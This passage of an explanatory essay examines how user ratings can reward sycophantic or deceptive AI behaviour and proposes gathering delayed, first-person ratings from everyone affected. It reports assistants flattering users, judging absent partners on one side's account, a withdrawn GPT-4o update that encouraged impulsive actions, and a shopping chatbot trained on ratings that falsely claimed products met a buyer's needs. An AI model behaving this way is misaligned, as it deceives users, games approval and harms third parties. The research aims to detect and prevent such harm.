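The ratings have other limits. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The sample also comes from one company's product. Approval and possible harm occur together in it, but that doesn't show that the harmful part of a conversation is what people liked.

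Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select the best one. The selected responses were about as likely to be disempowering as responses picked at random, so the reward model neither worsened the problem nor corrected it. It had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why its scores did not reflect the users' apparent preference for disempowering responses.

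Many of these conversations also affected people who were not taking part and so could not rate them. The false beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude told some users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and some users ended relationships based on such judgments.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, user ratings helped make a widely used model worse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

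The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's own early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes, such as the use of memories from earlier chats.

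Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The results were favourable. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the model. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

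The trial with users was unlikely to catch the mistake, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers' doubts were more useful because they came from a different source. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

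### People affected by someone else's assistant

The friend in the opening example at least knew about the quarrel, but other people may not know that an assistant is involved. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for a single user but came to involve other people. For example, an assistant may negotiate with someone on its user's behalf or search a mailbox containing friends' messages. A wearable assistant may record people nearby.

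Chen and colleagues identified 118 risks in these studies and recorded 123 roles that other people played. In 41 of those roles, the person received messages or was on the other side of an interaction that the assistant handled. In another 23, the person appeared only in the assistant's data or was just close enough for it to record or disturb. People in these 64 roles, about half the total, would not normally have a chance to rate the assistant.

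In such cases, a user can accurately rate their own outcome as good even though social welfare has fallen. If an assistant negotiates £50 a month off the rent for a flat, the tenant gains exactly what the landlord loses, but the tenant's rating reflects only the gain. If the assistant also misled the landlord about a rival offer, the tenant may never find out.

Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks, or 27%. For another 70 they had only suggested one, and for the other 16 they had recorded none. These figures describe the research literature, so they don't show how often each problem occurs. Chen and colleagues selected studies that reported a risk, and they didn't count benefits to other people, such as a clearer email or a better-organised family holiday. The total effect on people who aren't users could be positive or negative, and a developer can't tell which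 without asking them.

### Rating a response after its consequences

The simplest way to correct people's mistakes about themselves is to ask them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects from the purchase, so training on such ratings can reward a chatbot for raising expectations. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

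Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the shopper had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. The simulation could be inaccurate, but its errors did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so false claims could no longer improve the rating. A language model played the shoppers during training. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 real people. They scored each person's benefit as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one.

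| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two versions differed by only 0.05 points, well within the standard error of about 0.14. After people learned the outcome, the difference was 1.06 points, more than five times its standard error. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the version that served people much better.

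This is strong evidence for a simple case. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the participants found out within minutes. The effects of advice about a friendship may take months to appear, and the user never sees what would have happened with different advice. The training also used simulated shoppers, who may be easier or harder to mislead than real ones.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings in everyday life. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate a chatbot's answer straight away and again when they opened an email that seemed related to it. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 pairs, and lowered it in 32 of those. One participant had relied on a chatbot when confidently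 telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

The study shows that the method is practical, but it provides little evidence about how often people change their minds. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice. The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers compared five kinds of rating. If those comparisons were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about one in five.

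Some harms build up too slowly to show up in a single follow-up. *Position* (2026) describes a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about somebody's romantic interest. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay the user in facing the situation honestly. The paper proposes rewarding replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as those that help the user tolerate uncertainty or consider the other person's point of view. A more resource-intensive option is to train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out. Developers would still need to follow some users for long enough to check either proposal.

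### Asking the other people involved

Delayed ratings still leave out the friend who never received an apology. A developer could ask the user how the friend was affected, but the answers would probably be least reliable after flattering replies, when they matter most. Cheng and colleagues found that such replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so users who had read them might also underrate the friend's loss.

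Asking the friend as well would be better. A research team could recruit pairs of people who often deal with each other, such as couples, flatmates or colleagues, and get both people's consent. It could then give one member of each pair an assistant, randomly chosen to be flattering or candid, and ask both members a month later how the month had gone for them. Each person would still report only their own outcome, so nobody would have to judge the common good. In the opening example, the user would report half a unit more with the flattering assistant and the friend two units less, giving the correct total of −1.5.

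There is little evidence yet on how well this works with AI assistants. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which assistants planning trips for groups failed to learn some of the travellers' preferences, broke some of the group's constraints and served some members better than others. No study in the review had tested a method that turned everyone's preferences into a fair and workable plan.

### Two earlier experiments with groups

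*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published by Raphael Koster and colleagues in 2022, shows that self-interested votes can train an AI system well when everyone affected can vote. In the experiment, four players received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution scheme then divided it among the players. They tried two schemes for ten rounds each and voted for the one they wanted to use in a final stage.

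Suppose a rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and three poorer players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins grow to 27.2. Dividing them in proportion to the coins each player contributed would give the rich player 8.0 and the others 6.4 each. Dividing them equally would give everyone 6.8. Dividing them in proportion to the *fraction* of their coins that each player contributed would give the rich player 3.9 and the others 7.8 each.

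Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to design a scheme that would win the most votes, using simulated players that imitated people's earlier contributions and votes. Its scheme resembled the last of these schemes, but returned very little to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. New groups of real players preferred it to all three standard schemes.

The game avoided both problems with rater feedback. Players had experienced each scheme before they voted and could count their coins, and the schemes affected nobody outside the group. Unequal stakes remained a possible weakness, because the training rewarded votes regardless of how much each player gained.

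A year later, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tried to remove self-interest from the choice. The method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested choosing principles for a society as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in it. In five studies, 2,508 participants gathered wood from virtual trees in groups of four, with an AI assistant to help them. Some positions in the group were much more productive than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or maximize the group's total, which meant helping the best-off.

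People who did not yet know their own position were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off. In the two largest studies, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times those of people who knew. They were also more likely to keep that choice when a new position made it worse for them. In one of the large studies, 66% kept it, compared with 30% of people who had known their position from the start. The effect was not statistically significant in a study that labelled the principles only "A" and "B", so it may depend partly on how researchers describe the options.

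Harsanyi had expected people behind a veil to choose the greatest total, and Rawls had expected them to protect the worst off. The participants' choices were closer to what Rawls expected, which is awkward for anyone who wants to estimate a sum. A veil can help a developer decide which measure of welfare to use, including how much priority to give to people who are badly off, but the developer still needs people's reports about their own outcomes to learn how much a particular response helps or harms them.

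Later studies used written opinions instead of choices between fixed options. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to turn a group's differing views on a political question into a statement its members could endorse. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their opinions on public policy were closer to social judgments than to self-regarding ones.

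### A procedure for collecting first-person ratings

A team that wants to use people's ratings of their own experience could take the following steps.

1. **List everyone the responses affect.** For each kind of request, write down who besides the user could gain or lose. A question about a spreadsheet may affect nobody else, while a message to a former partner always does. This shows where ratings from users alone are enough.

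2. **Draw a random sample of users, and recruit some of the other people.** Don't rely on whoever presses a feedback button. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that the forms were often hard to find or unclear. For requests that affect someone else, recruit pairs. Where the other person can't answer, as with a small child, ask somebody who knows them and mark the answer as second-hand.

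3. **Assign versions of the model at random.** Otherwise the comparison may reflect who chose which version. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a four-week study of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the types of chatbot and conversation that the researchers assigned made no significant difference. Heavy use may have harmed people, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

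4. **Ask about effects on the person who is answering.** "How much better or worse off did this answer leave you?" is more useful than "Was this a good answer?", which people may answer by judging its style. Ask for the size of the effect as well as its direction. Put any question about other people separately, so that nobody's gain enters the total twice.

5. **Ask at least twice.** Collect one rating straight away and another when the consequences should be clear. That may be an hour later for computer code, a week for a purchase and several months for advice about a relationship. Contact everyone in the sample, including people who have stopped using the product. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.3, the team needs about 660 follow-up answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. If a third of people reply, that means contacting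 about 2,000 per version.

6. **Record what a thumbs up leaves out.** With people's consent, keep a record of who gave each rating, which version they used, whether they followed the advice and what happened next. Record who did not reply, too.

7. **Add up the effects for each conversation.** Suppose users gain 0.3 units on average, and 40% of conversations affect one other person, who loses one unit on average. The total effect is 0.3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1 units per conversation. Report the figures for users and for other people separately as well, because the total hides who is losing.

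8. **Look for signs that the ratings mislead.** Any of these results is a reason to stop using immediate ratings as a training signal for that kind of request:
   - The version that wins on immediate ratings loses on delayed ones.
   - Users report gains while the other people involved report losses.
   - Ratings stay high where a fact-check shows that the answer was false. This check matters most for false beliefs, since people who hold them may go on approving.
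   - Replies that take the user's side get higher ratings even in test cases where almost everyone else thinks the user is in the wrong.
   - Experienced testers are uneasy about a version that users like.

9. **Decide in advance which results will block a release.** Write the limits down before anyone sees the ratings, and give someone outside the product team the authority to enforce them. OpenAI had its testers' warnings before it released the flattering update, but it had no rule that made favourable ratings from users give way to them.
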